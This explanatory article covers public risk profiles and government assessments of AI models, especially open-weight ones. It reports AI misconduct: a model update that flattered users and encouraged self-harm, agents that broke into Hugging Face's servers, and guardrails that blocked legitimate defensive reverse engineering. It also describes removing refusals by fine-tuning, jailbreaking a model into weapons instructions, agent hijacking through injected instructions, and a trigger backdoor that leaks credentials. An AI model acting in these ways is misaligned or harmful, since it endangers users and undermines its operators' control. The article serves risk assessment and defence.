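# Public risk profiles and government-published risk assessments for AI models

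## What a public risk profile is

A public risk profile is a published, structured account of the harm that one artificial intelligence (AI) model or system could cause, the measures against that harm, and the risk that remains. Developers, outside testers and government agencies write these profiles, under various names, for people who must make decisions about a model they did not build.

One such reader is a hospital IT department that wants to download a language model and run it on the hospital's own servers, to summarise patient notes without sending them to an outside company. The staff need to know how often the model gets a dose or an allergy wrong, and whether hidden instructions in an incoming email could make it act in ways that harm the hospital. They also need to know whether the model will still refuse the requests it refuses today if they train it further on local records,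 and how they will hear about any flaw found later. Government bodies have similar worries. CyberScoop reported that in 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance that covers the risks of running unverifiable downloadable models on sensitive networks.

A public risk profile reports the results of a risk assessment to outsiders. The assessment is the work of estimating how likely a model's harms are and how severe they would be. Its readers are usually the people who decide whether to release or buy the model, and much of it may never leave their organisation. A system card (or model card) is the document that a developer publishes about its own model, with test results and limitations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, lists technical details, intended uses and performance in tests among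 the contents of a model card. A card describes the model's strengths as well as its dangers, and mostly serves customers and researchers. Anyone can write a risk profile, including a tester whom the developer never invited. The boundary between the two is loose in practice, since a thorough system card may contain most of what a profile needs. The US standards institute NIST also uses "profile" to mean guidance on a whole class of systems.

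A model's profile covers only part of what the hospital would install. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes guidance from the US National Security Agency and its allies that lists six components of an AI supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Each can introduce its own vulnerabilities.

The phrase "open-source AI risk profile" can mean a profile that anyone may read, copy and reuse. It can also mean a profile made with open tools, so that others can rerun the tests and check the results, or a profile of a model that anyone may download, whatever the profile's own terms of use. A profile can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, a government can test a downloadable model with secret questions, and a company can publish a freely reusable profile of a model that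 the public can't download. The hospital would like a profile that meets all three. Downloadable models need the longest explanation because their properties change what a profile has to cover.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces from a given input. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with adequate hardware can run, alter and share the model. Most of these developers don't release the training data or training code. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses "open-weight" rather than the looser term "open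 source".

Developers protect a model with system-level and model-level safeguards, and a user who has the weights can undo both. System-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, run around the model. Anyone who runs the model independently can leave them off, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can reverse this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the cost for one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Many people can avoid that cost by downloading a model that has already been altered. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models,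 lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means stripped of refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any safeguard on an open-weight model, but some measures make this harder. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore went a little too far when he told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". One measure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In some experiments this significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. It was ineffective in one trial on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much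 the same knowledge.

Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. If the hospital's staff adapt a model to their own discharge letters, the adapted model may refuse fewer requests than the original. A profile of the original would then no longer describe the model the hospital uses.

The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but no reliable method exists to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. The French company Mistral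 released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Size makes some difference because, as NTIA notes, large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests can work. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This is compatible with the House committee's figure, since removing a very large model's safeguards may cost much less than running it at scale.

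Developers of open-weight models also lose control over repairs. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but a corrected open-weight model helps only those who install it, and some users may not know they need to. People rename and adapt open-weight models and build them into other products, often without naming the original. The House Homeland Security Committee considers the results far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. For example, Cursor, a US company that makes a coding tool, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A hospital that buys finished software could be running a model whose risk profile is listed under a name the hospital doesn't recognize.

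Open weights also have benefits. They let the hospital keep patient records on its premises, which is why it wants the model. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Testers can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would have. Defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse their requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails blocked the reverse engineering as if it were an attack. CBS News reports that the company then turned to open-weight models. More than 70 companies signed a letter that month arguing that open-weight models broaden defensive capability and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed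 the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The Hugging Face case supports the narrower point that a defender can need open weights, but it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

The question becomes more urgent as open-weight models improve. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that lag holds, a hacking skill that testers find in a closed model today will be available in a downloadable model within a year.

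### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A list of a model's dangerous capabilities is a poor measure of the danger of releasing it, because people may already be able to do those things without it.

The risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people of modest skill each try to break into a hospital's booking system. With search engines and ordinary software, 20 succeed. With the open-weight models already in circulation, 50 do. With a developer's new, better model, 56 succeed if the developer sells access behind filters, and 60 succeed if it publishes the weights. Suppose also that everyone who succeeds with weaker help would succeed with stronger help. A report could accurately state that 60 attackers succeed with the new model, but 50 of them would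 have succeeded without it. The model therefore adds ten successful attackers, four of whom succeed only because the developer published the weights instead of selling access.

NTIA defines marginal risk strictly. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from non-AI technology and lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already public. Of the 60 successful attackers in the example, only the last four meet all three conditions.

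The choice of baseline also causes disagreement. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for such comparisons. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk that open weights would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer. In the example, the figure of 56 depends on the filters. If attackers can easily get past them with the right prompts, the figure rises towards 60 and publishing the weights adds almost no risk. Defences also change in response to the new model. If hospitals use it to find and fix holes in their own systems, every figure may fall.

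Judging each release only by the risk it adds can hide a cumulative increase, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose there are 50 successful attackers and each of the next five releases adds ten more. Each increase looks minor, but the total doubles to 100. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each addition against it. NTIA likewise rejects the argument that an unsafe open model is acceptable because equally unsafe systems already exist.

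Researchers measure marginal risk with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found that chatbots from 2023 gave little help with biological weapons, since participants without them found the relevant information at similar rates. These results are useful evidence only about those chatbots, not about the far more capable models that a hospital could download today.

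### The NTIA report and US policy since

NTIA wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for a study of powerful models with public weights. NTIA judged that risks meeting all three conditions were difficult to assess on the evidence available at the time. On 30 July 2024, it therefore advised the government to monitor actively for risks and not to restrict the weights of systems then available.

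The agency also explained that the evidence was thin because most research on what such models can do uses models that have already been released, and it reveals little about the next one. Evidence strong enough to justify holding back a model's weights might therefore come too late, after the developer has published them.

That advice dates from the Biden administration. The Trump administration has kept the lenient part of it and also actively promotes open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says open-source and open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt American ones as their standard, FedScoop (2025) reported. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told the leading US companies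 that open-weight models would stay outside it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) added the qualification "at least for now". Only a test before release could produce evidence while a developer can still act on it, so the exemption leaves open the gap that NTIA had described.

The restrictions that have appeared since then depend on a model's country of origin. An order that became public in October 2026 bars the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from federal civilian agencies. In November the chairmen of two House committees asked for the same ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contracts. The Straits Times reported on 24 November, in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, that the administration was considering whether to make US companies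 disclose their use of Chinese models, and that a White House official had reaffirmed its "strong support" for open weights in general. Origin may well matter to a buyer, for instance if a developer has built in hidden behaviour. But it is a different criterion from marginal risk, since an American open-weight model of equal ability could not be recalled either.

### Who publishes a profile

A model's developer knows the most about it, including what went into the training data and which tests went badly, but also wants people to use it. Competitors have interests too, and these affect the whole debate over open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive campaigns for open ones, sells more chips when many companies run their own models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes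 that most of the big technology companies behind the letter defending open weights have business interests in them. The framework by Tse and colleagues comes partly from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which publishes open-weight models. It leaves out the risk that humans lose control of a model, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. The reasoning is defensible, but readers should know that Z.AI has an interest in open release.

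Outside evaluators with no model to sell can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, but they may have other commercial interests. Mindgard, for example, helps organisations defend their AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about attacks. CBS News reports that Mindgard spent a week on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 and got it to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's warning. This is good evidence that persistent testers can get past the model's refusals. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the published account includes no check of whether the instructions would work and no comparison with what a determined person could find elsewhere.

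Governments can draw on classified information and on weapons expertise that few companies have, but they also have rivals. The House Homeland Security Committee opens its report on Chinese models by comparing them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, and recommends building an American alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote US open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). Even if everything a government publishes with such aims is correct, the hospital could still have a detailed account of one country's models and nothing to compare it with.

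Some findings may be too dangerous for any publisher to release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Publishing working instructions for removing the safeguards from a particular open-weight model would create this risk, and the developer could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

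## Two templates: Credo AI's Risk Profile and NIST's Generative AI Profile

A hospital that wants to compare two models needs profiles with the same headings. Otherwise, when a profile leaves out a risk, the hospital can't tell whether the developer found no problem or never looked for one. Developers have mostly chosen their own headings, but two organisations proposed standard ones in 2023 and 2024. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, designed a template for profiles of individual AI products. NIST published a profile of generative AI as a whole, with advice on managing its risks.

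### Credo AI's template

Sherman and Eisenberg wrote *AI Risk Profiles* (2024) for corporate buyers and for regulators who know something about AI. They argue that the documents developers usually publish serve these readers badly. Model cards address a fairly technical audience and have no standard list of risks. They also concentrate on intended uses, although people use general-purpose models in many ways their developers never planned. The long technical reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain more detail, but they also lack a standard list of risks and are hard for non-specialists to follow.

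Both authors worked for Credo AI, which put their example profiles in the vendor directory on its website. The company stands to gain if buyers come to expect such documents. The template has nine risk categories, shown here with questions the hospital might ask under each.

| Category | What it covers | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and misuse | Deliberate use for harm, such as deepfakes or automated cyberattacks | Could someone on the staff use the model to forge a referral? |
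| Compliance | Breaches of laws, regulations and ethical guidelines, including copyright | Does our use of the model comply with health privacy law? |
| Environmental and societal impact | Job losses, effects on mental health, resource use and carbon emissions | How much electricity will our servers need? |
| Explainability and transparency | Whether people can understand the system's decisions, and how open the developer is about data and methods | Can a doctor see which note a summary came from? |
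| Fairness and bias | Decisions that systematically disadvantage some groups | Are summaries worse for patients who speak little English? |
| Long-term and existential risk | Speculative harm to civilisation from future advanced systems | (Little that a hospital could check) |
| Performance and robustness | Whether the system does its job, including on unusual inputs | How often does it get a dose wrong? |
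| Privacy | The data a system collects, how it processes them and what it infers | Could one patient's details turn up in another's summary? |
| Security | Weaknesses that compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality | Could an incoming email change what the model does? |

The categories overlap. For example, a credit-scoring system that discriminates is a problem of fairness, compliance and societal impact. Sherman and Eisenberg accept the overlap because they would rather record a risk twice than miss it.

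The security category fits open-weight models poorly. Leaked weights are a special concern there because a leak could worsen the risks in other categories. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights deliberately, so a profiler has to account for the consequences under those other categories, especially abuse and misuse.

To fill in the template, the profiler first lists risk scenarios, which are specific ways that any use of the system, intended or not, could turn out badly. The profiler then judges whether each scenario is likely and serious enough to include. Sherman and Eisenberg admit that this leaves a lot to individual judgement, since the field has no settled list of scenarios or agreed threshold for including them. The evidence comes from academic papers, marketing material, independent tests of the system and tests of similar systems.

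One of the five profiled products is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Each profile opens with an executive summary of the main risks. The introduction then describes the system's inputs, its outputs and the uses its developer intends. It also comments on the developer's reputation and on important stakeholders such as investors, so a reader would expect Copilot's profile to mention GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

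The central section begins with a summary table. Copilot's table shows which of the nine risks are present and which of them GitHub has built a mitigation for, meaning any measure that makes a risk less likely or less severe. The profiler then describes the scenarios under each category. An obvious scenario under compliance would be Copilot suggesting code that closely copies someone's copyrighted program. The next section covers evaluations and relies mainly on benchmark results that developers have published about their own systems. In the last part, the profiler checks the product against eight laws and standards, including the EU's data protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act.

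The main advantage of a Risk Profile over a model card is that it lists each risk next to the measure against it. For Sherman and Eisenberg, a tick in the mitigation column means only that the developer has done more than was done for a hypothetical model trained purely for performance and run on infrastructure with a high tolerance for risk. The tick doesn't show how well the measure works, which they consider hard to establish for most mitigations.

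A table of ticks also gives every risk the same weight. Suppose the hospital faces two risks. One has a 10% chance each year of doing 50 units of harm, and the other has a 0.01% chance of doing 10,000 units. A score that multiplied probability by harm would give the first risk 5 units a year and the second 1, but the table shows them as identical. However, if the profiler guessed that the second would do 100,000 units of harm, its score would rise to 10, above the first, and nobody has the data to settle that guess. Sherman and Eisenberg chose ticks as the more conservative option, and hoped that someone would later develop a score whose subjective weights readers could see.

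### What an outside profiler can't find out

Sherman and Eisenberg wrote all five profiles from public information, without the vendors' help, which left them free to include facts that would embarrass a vendor. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in the preprint of the same paper, thought that developers would find it particularly hard to be impartial about their own explainability and transparency. But an outside profiler has no access to unpublished test results or to the developer's knowledge of how its system tends to fail. Many developers also decline to describe their training data, citing competition or the danger of misuse. The template can at least show where information is missing and why.

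Another weakness of an outsider's evaluations section is that most of its numbers come from the developer. The profiler independently chooses which results to report and how to interpret them, but the measurements aren't independent unless someone other than the developer has tested the product. This is easier to fix for an open-weight model, because the profiler can download it and run the tests.

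The other four products were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT interfaces, Microsoft Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. None of the five was an open-weight model, and customers reached all of them through the vendor's service. If the hospital downloads a model and runs it itself, a tick the developer received for a filter on its own servers no longer applies. To cover that case, the mitigation column would need to separate model-level from system-level safeguards.

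Sherman and Eisenberg wanted profilers to keep revising a profile after release, using databases of AI incidents to see which scenarios had occurred. That is a lot of work for a profiler the developer doesn't pay. In the 2023 preprint, they suggested that AI systems could eventually help gather and condense the documents, and might even answer buyers' questions about risk directly. The conference version omits that passage.

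### NIST's profile of generative AI

In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, NIST tells organisations to identify the possible harms of their AI systems. Sherman and Eisenberg complained that the framework gave little practical help in doing so. NIST provided more help in July 2024 with its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). President Biden had requested the profile in Executive Order 14110, which also led to the NTIA report on open weights.

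A NIST profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile covers systems that generate text, images and other content. The hospital could use it to decide what to ask model developers and what to check itself, but not to choose between two models, because it contains no test results or product ratings.

NIST's Generative AI Profile describes twelve risks. Five concern what a system produces: confabulation (false statements presented confidently), dangerous or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, information that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and damage to "information integrity", such as large-scale disinformation. Three more are data privacy, intellectual property, and harmful bias or homogenization. The remaining four are environmental impacts, information security, "human-AI configuration" and "value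 chain and component integration". Human-AI configuration covers people and systems working together badly, for example when a tired doctor stops checking a system's summaries. Value chain and component integration covers third-party components that nobody has properly vetted.

Most of these have a counterpart among Credo AI's nine categories. The value chain risk is the most useful addition for a hospital that downloads a model, since someone may have altered the model before the hospital received it. NIST left out long-term and existential risk because it limited the profile to risks for which there was already empirical evidence, excluding speculative ones from more advanced future systems. That makes each entry easier to defend, but it ties the list to the evidence available in mid-2024, which on biological threats meant early uplift studies.

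After the risks, the profile lists just over 200 suggested actions, which NIST attached to its existing framework. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting and its possible harms, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers how to respond to the results. Each function has numbered subcategories, and the profile has a table of actions for many of them. Each action has an identifier and a label showing which of the twelve risks it addresses. Below each table, NIST lists the kinds of people who might do the work.

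Confabulation is an example of how the parts connect. NIST describes it using the hospital's own case, in which a false summary of patient records could lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST adds that a model may give logical-looking steps for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to spot. One relevant subcategory is Measure 2.5, under which an organisation demonstrates that a system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the developer built it.

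Two of the actions there are labelled as addressing confabulation. MS-2.5-001 is to avoid drawing conclusions about a system's performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. MS-2.5-003 is to check the sources and citations in the system's outputs before and after deployment. For the hospital, this would mean comparing a proper sample of summaries with the original notes, and doing so again once doctors are using the system.

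NIST does not set the sample size or the number of wrong doses that would rule a model out. Two hospitals could follow the same actions and find the same error rate, yet one could install the model and the other reject it. That may be reasonable in guidance for every industry, since an error rate that is harmless in advertising copy could kill a patient. But a supplier's claim to follow the NIST profile is weak evidence about its product unless it also publishes its results and the limits it set.

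President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The plan did not name the generative AI profile, but the profile has entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, so making the same changes there would affect at least three of its twelve risks. It is unclear whether NIST has revised the profile, so a buyer should ask a supplier which edition it followed.

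### Berkeley's stricter version

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more demanding profile based on the same framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of large models. The first version appeared in November 2023, before NIST's profile, and version 1.1 followed in January 2025.

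NIST offers a long list of steps and lets each organisation choose from it, while the Berkeley group picks out a short list of minimum steps for developers. Developers should set limits in advance on the risk they will tolerate, identify foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and use adversarial testers to look for dangerous capabilities. They should also track important risks that nobody can yet measure. They should then use this work to decide explicitly whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release. If a developer followed this advice, a reader could compare the test results with a limit the developer had set before seeing them.

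The guidance is strictest about open weights. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should first offer controlled access and wait long enough to see whether substantial harms emerge. It should publish the weights only when it is confident enough that it can manage the risks, including misuse. The largest and most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluations before release. The guidance is compatible with NTIA's advice against restrictions, because NTIA was considering what the government should prohibit, while the Berkeley group was advising developers on good practice.

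A staged release also partly solves NTIA's problem that the evidence arrives too late. If users find a flaw during the controlled period, the developer can still fix it for everybody. The method works less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers may behave differently on a monitored service than they would with a private copy.

The Berkeley researchers tested drafts of the first version on four already released models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Only Llama 2 had downloadable weights. Retrospective tests like these have the same limit as Sherman and Eisenberg's profiles. If the public documents don't mention a step, an outsider can't tell whether the developer skipped it or did it without disclosing it.

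The Berkeley profile also recommends that developers share much of their documentation publicly, for example in system cards, but it allows them to leave out some details that would help with misuse, such as security vulnerabilities. Omitting a detail is easier to justify if auditors or organisations that share threat information can see it. The hospital would then know that somebody other than the developer had examined the missing part. The exception is still loose, because the developer decides which details are too dangerous to publish.

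### Tools that fill in the templates

Anyone writing a profile to satisfy all these documents would have to match several lists of risks that use different names for similar things. IBM's AI Atlas Nexus, an open-source project, does part of this matching. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes it under its earlier name, Risk Atlas Nexus. The project stores risks, mitigating actions and tests as a network of linked entries. For example, IBM's catalogue uses "hallucination" where NIST uses "confabulation", and a link between the two lets a user move from IBM's description to NIST's suggested actions. Other links lead from a risk to benchmarks that measure it and to software that detects it in a model's output.

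The project can also use a language model for some of the work, much as the 2023 preprint had suggested. A user describes what they want an AI system for, and the language model proposes relevant risks and drafts answers to a governance questionnaire. This saves time, but the draft can be wrong or incomplete, and a missing risk is harder to notice than one wrongly included. The links between risks and benchmarks also don't show that a benchmark measures its risk well. IBM sells governance software and publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in both halves of the project.

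On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a larger collection of tools developed with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it combines shared definitions of risk, tests, and further training meant to reduce the risks the tests find. A developer can test a model, train it further and test it again to see whether the training helped. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, a Chinese report on the launch, adds that Cisco contributed models and tools for purposes such as code security, protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent, so that an operator has evidence beyond whether the model refused.

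The definitions come from a taxonomy that Microsoft and Nvidia had published in October. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, announced it as part of a joint paper for companies that use open-weight models. The taxonomy has five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias) and 30 more specific types of risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Anyone can propose changes to it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

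The paper's most useful advice for the hospital is to "establish provenance before behavior". Before running any of these tests, companies should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk, because someone may have merged or compressed it before it reached them. Like fine-tuning, these changes can weaken a model's safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks.

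Help Net Security describes an experiment that shows why good test results can't replace this check. Using only a public dataset and a rented processor, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and met the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong. A signature would expose a copy that a stranger had altered in this way, but not a backdoor added by the original developer, who would have signed that version too.

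Nvidia and Microsoft both have commercial reasons to make open-weight models look manageable. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* reports that Nvidia brought together Microsoft, IBM and more than 30 other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance three days after Nvidia's chief executive shared the July 2026 letter defending such models. Alliance members also worked on Model Risk Bench. Nvidia has more at stake than chip sales, since it makes its own open-weight models and expects to buy Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* covers the open-weight models Nvidia announced at the same conference as the test suite. Microsoft's interest is in its cloud service. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that a wider choice of models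 there gives customers fewer reasons to go to a rival.

These interests are a reason to look closely at which risks the companies chose to measure first, though they don't make the tests wrong, and outsiders can check the public ones. The earliest prominent use of the taxonomy is a public ranking that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on the same day. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company's Safety Index combines four existing public evaluations with a new one that uses common adversarial techniques to try to get past a model's refusals.

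The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. It gives more weight to the refusals. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refused 99% and answered 72%. The second might be the better choice for a public chatbot, but it could frustrate the staff of a poisons unit, who ask about toxic substances all day. The hospital should look at both rates as well as the score.

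The first version of the index covers a small part of the taxonomy. It tests whether models will help with cyberattacks, self-harm, harm to children, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns, which its industry partners had identified as the most worrying. Several of those partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make models themselves. Artificial Analysis has postponed data protection, human-AI interaction and bias, partly because the right answer in those areas often depends on context or judgement. The postponed areas include leaks of personal data, which would matter a great deal to the hospital. The index also doesn't test whether a model can summarise a patient's notes correctly.

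The test conditions also differ between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis sends its requests to closed models through the developer's own service, so any filters there can improve the score. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. The scores fairly reflect what an attacker would face in each case, if the attacker doesn't modify the open-weight model. They understate the protection at a hospital that adds good filters of its own.

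However, the scores overstate the safety of open-weight models against determined attackers, because the index measures refusals that such an attacker would remove first. A high score is better evidence of how a model will respond to the hospital's own staff than of how much its release will help criminals.

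## US government assessments of Chinese open-weight models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the US government published five assessments of open-weight models from Chinese companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit inside NIST, wrote four of them alone and the fifth with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as CAISI explained when it announced its first results. The hospital could download any of these models, but what its staff could learn from the assessments varies a lot.

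| Model | Published | Capabilities | Agent hijacking | Refusals and jailbreaks | Chinese Communist Party narratives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
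| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Hacking only | No | In part | No | No |

Only the 2025 DeepSeek assessment and the GLM-5.2 report resemble a full risk profile. The other three mostly measure what a model can do.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The American and DeepSeek models were close on questions about science and general knowledge, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, which describes the full report.

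The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading and sending email. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that puts malicious instructions into material the agent will read, to make it do something harmful. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

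A ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%, and the hospital would react very differently to each. Cybernews gives one of the underlying rates, reporting that attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. This rate covers a different DeepSeek model and a single type of attack, but it is high enough to rule out connecting V3.1 to an inbox without other protection.

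CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American reference models to 8%. This gap matters more for casual misuse than for determined criminals, who could strip the refusals from either gpt-oss or R1-0528.

CAISI asked models about politically sensitive subjects and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. A newspaper or a school would have reason to care about this,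 but hospital staff who use a model to summarise patient notes might never ask it such a question.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next assessment was a short web page about Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement varied by test. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5 and V3.1 scored 36.7. On Cybench, another hacking test, both scored 40.0, while the American open-weight model gpt-oss scored 49.5.

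When CAISI asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect. These figures can't be compared with the 2025 percentages for DeepSeek V3.1, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points to the test.

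In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI and DeepSeek used different benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. A developer that writes its own report after seeing the results can leave out benchmarks on which its model did poorly.

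CAISI also used tests whose questions are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because V4 Pro had met some of the public problems, or their solutions, in training, or because it is worse at the kind of work PortBench requires. The scores alone are not enough to separate these two explanations.

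### How CAISI puts models on one scale

To combine many benchmarks into a single number, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. An examiner with a large table of right and wrong answers can use it to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability p that the model succeeds is:

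p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

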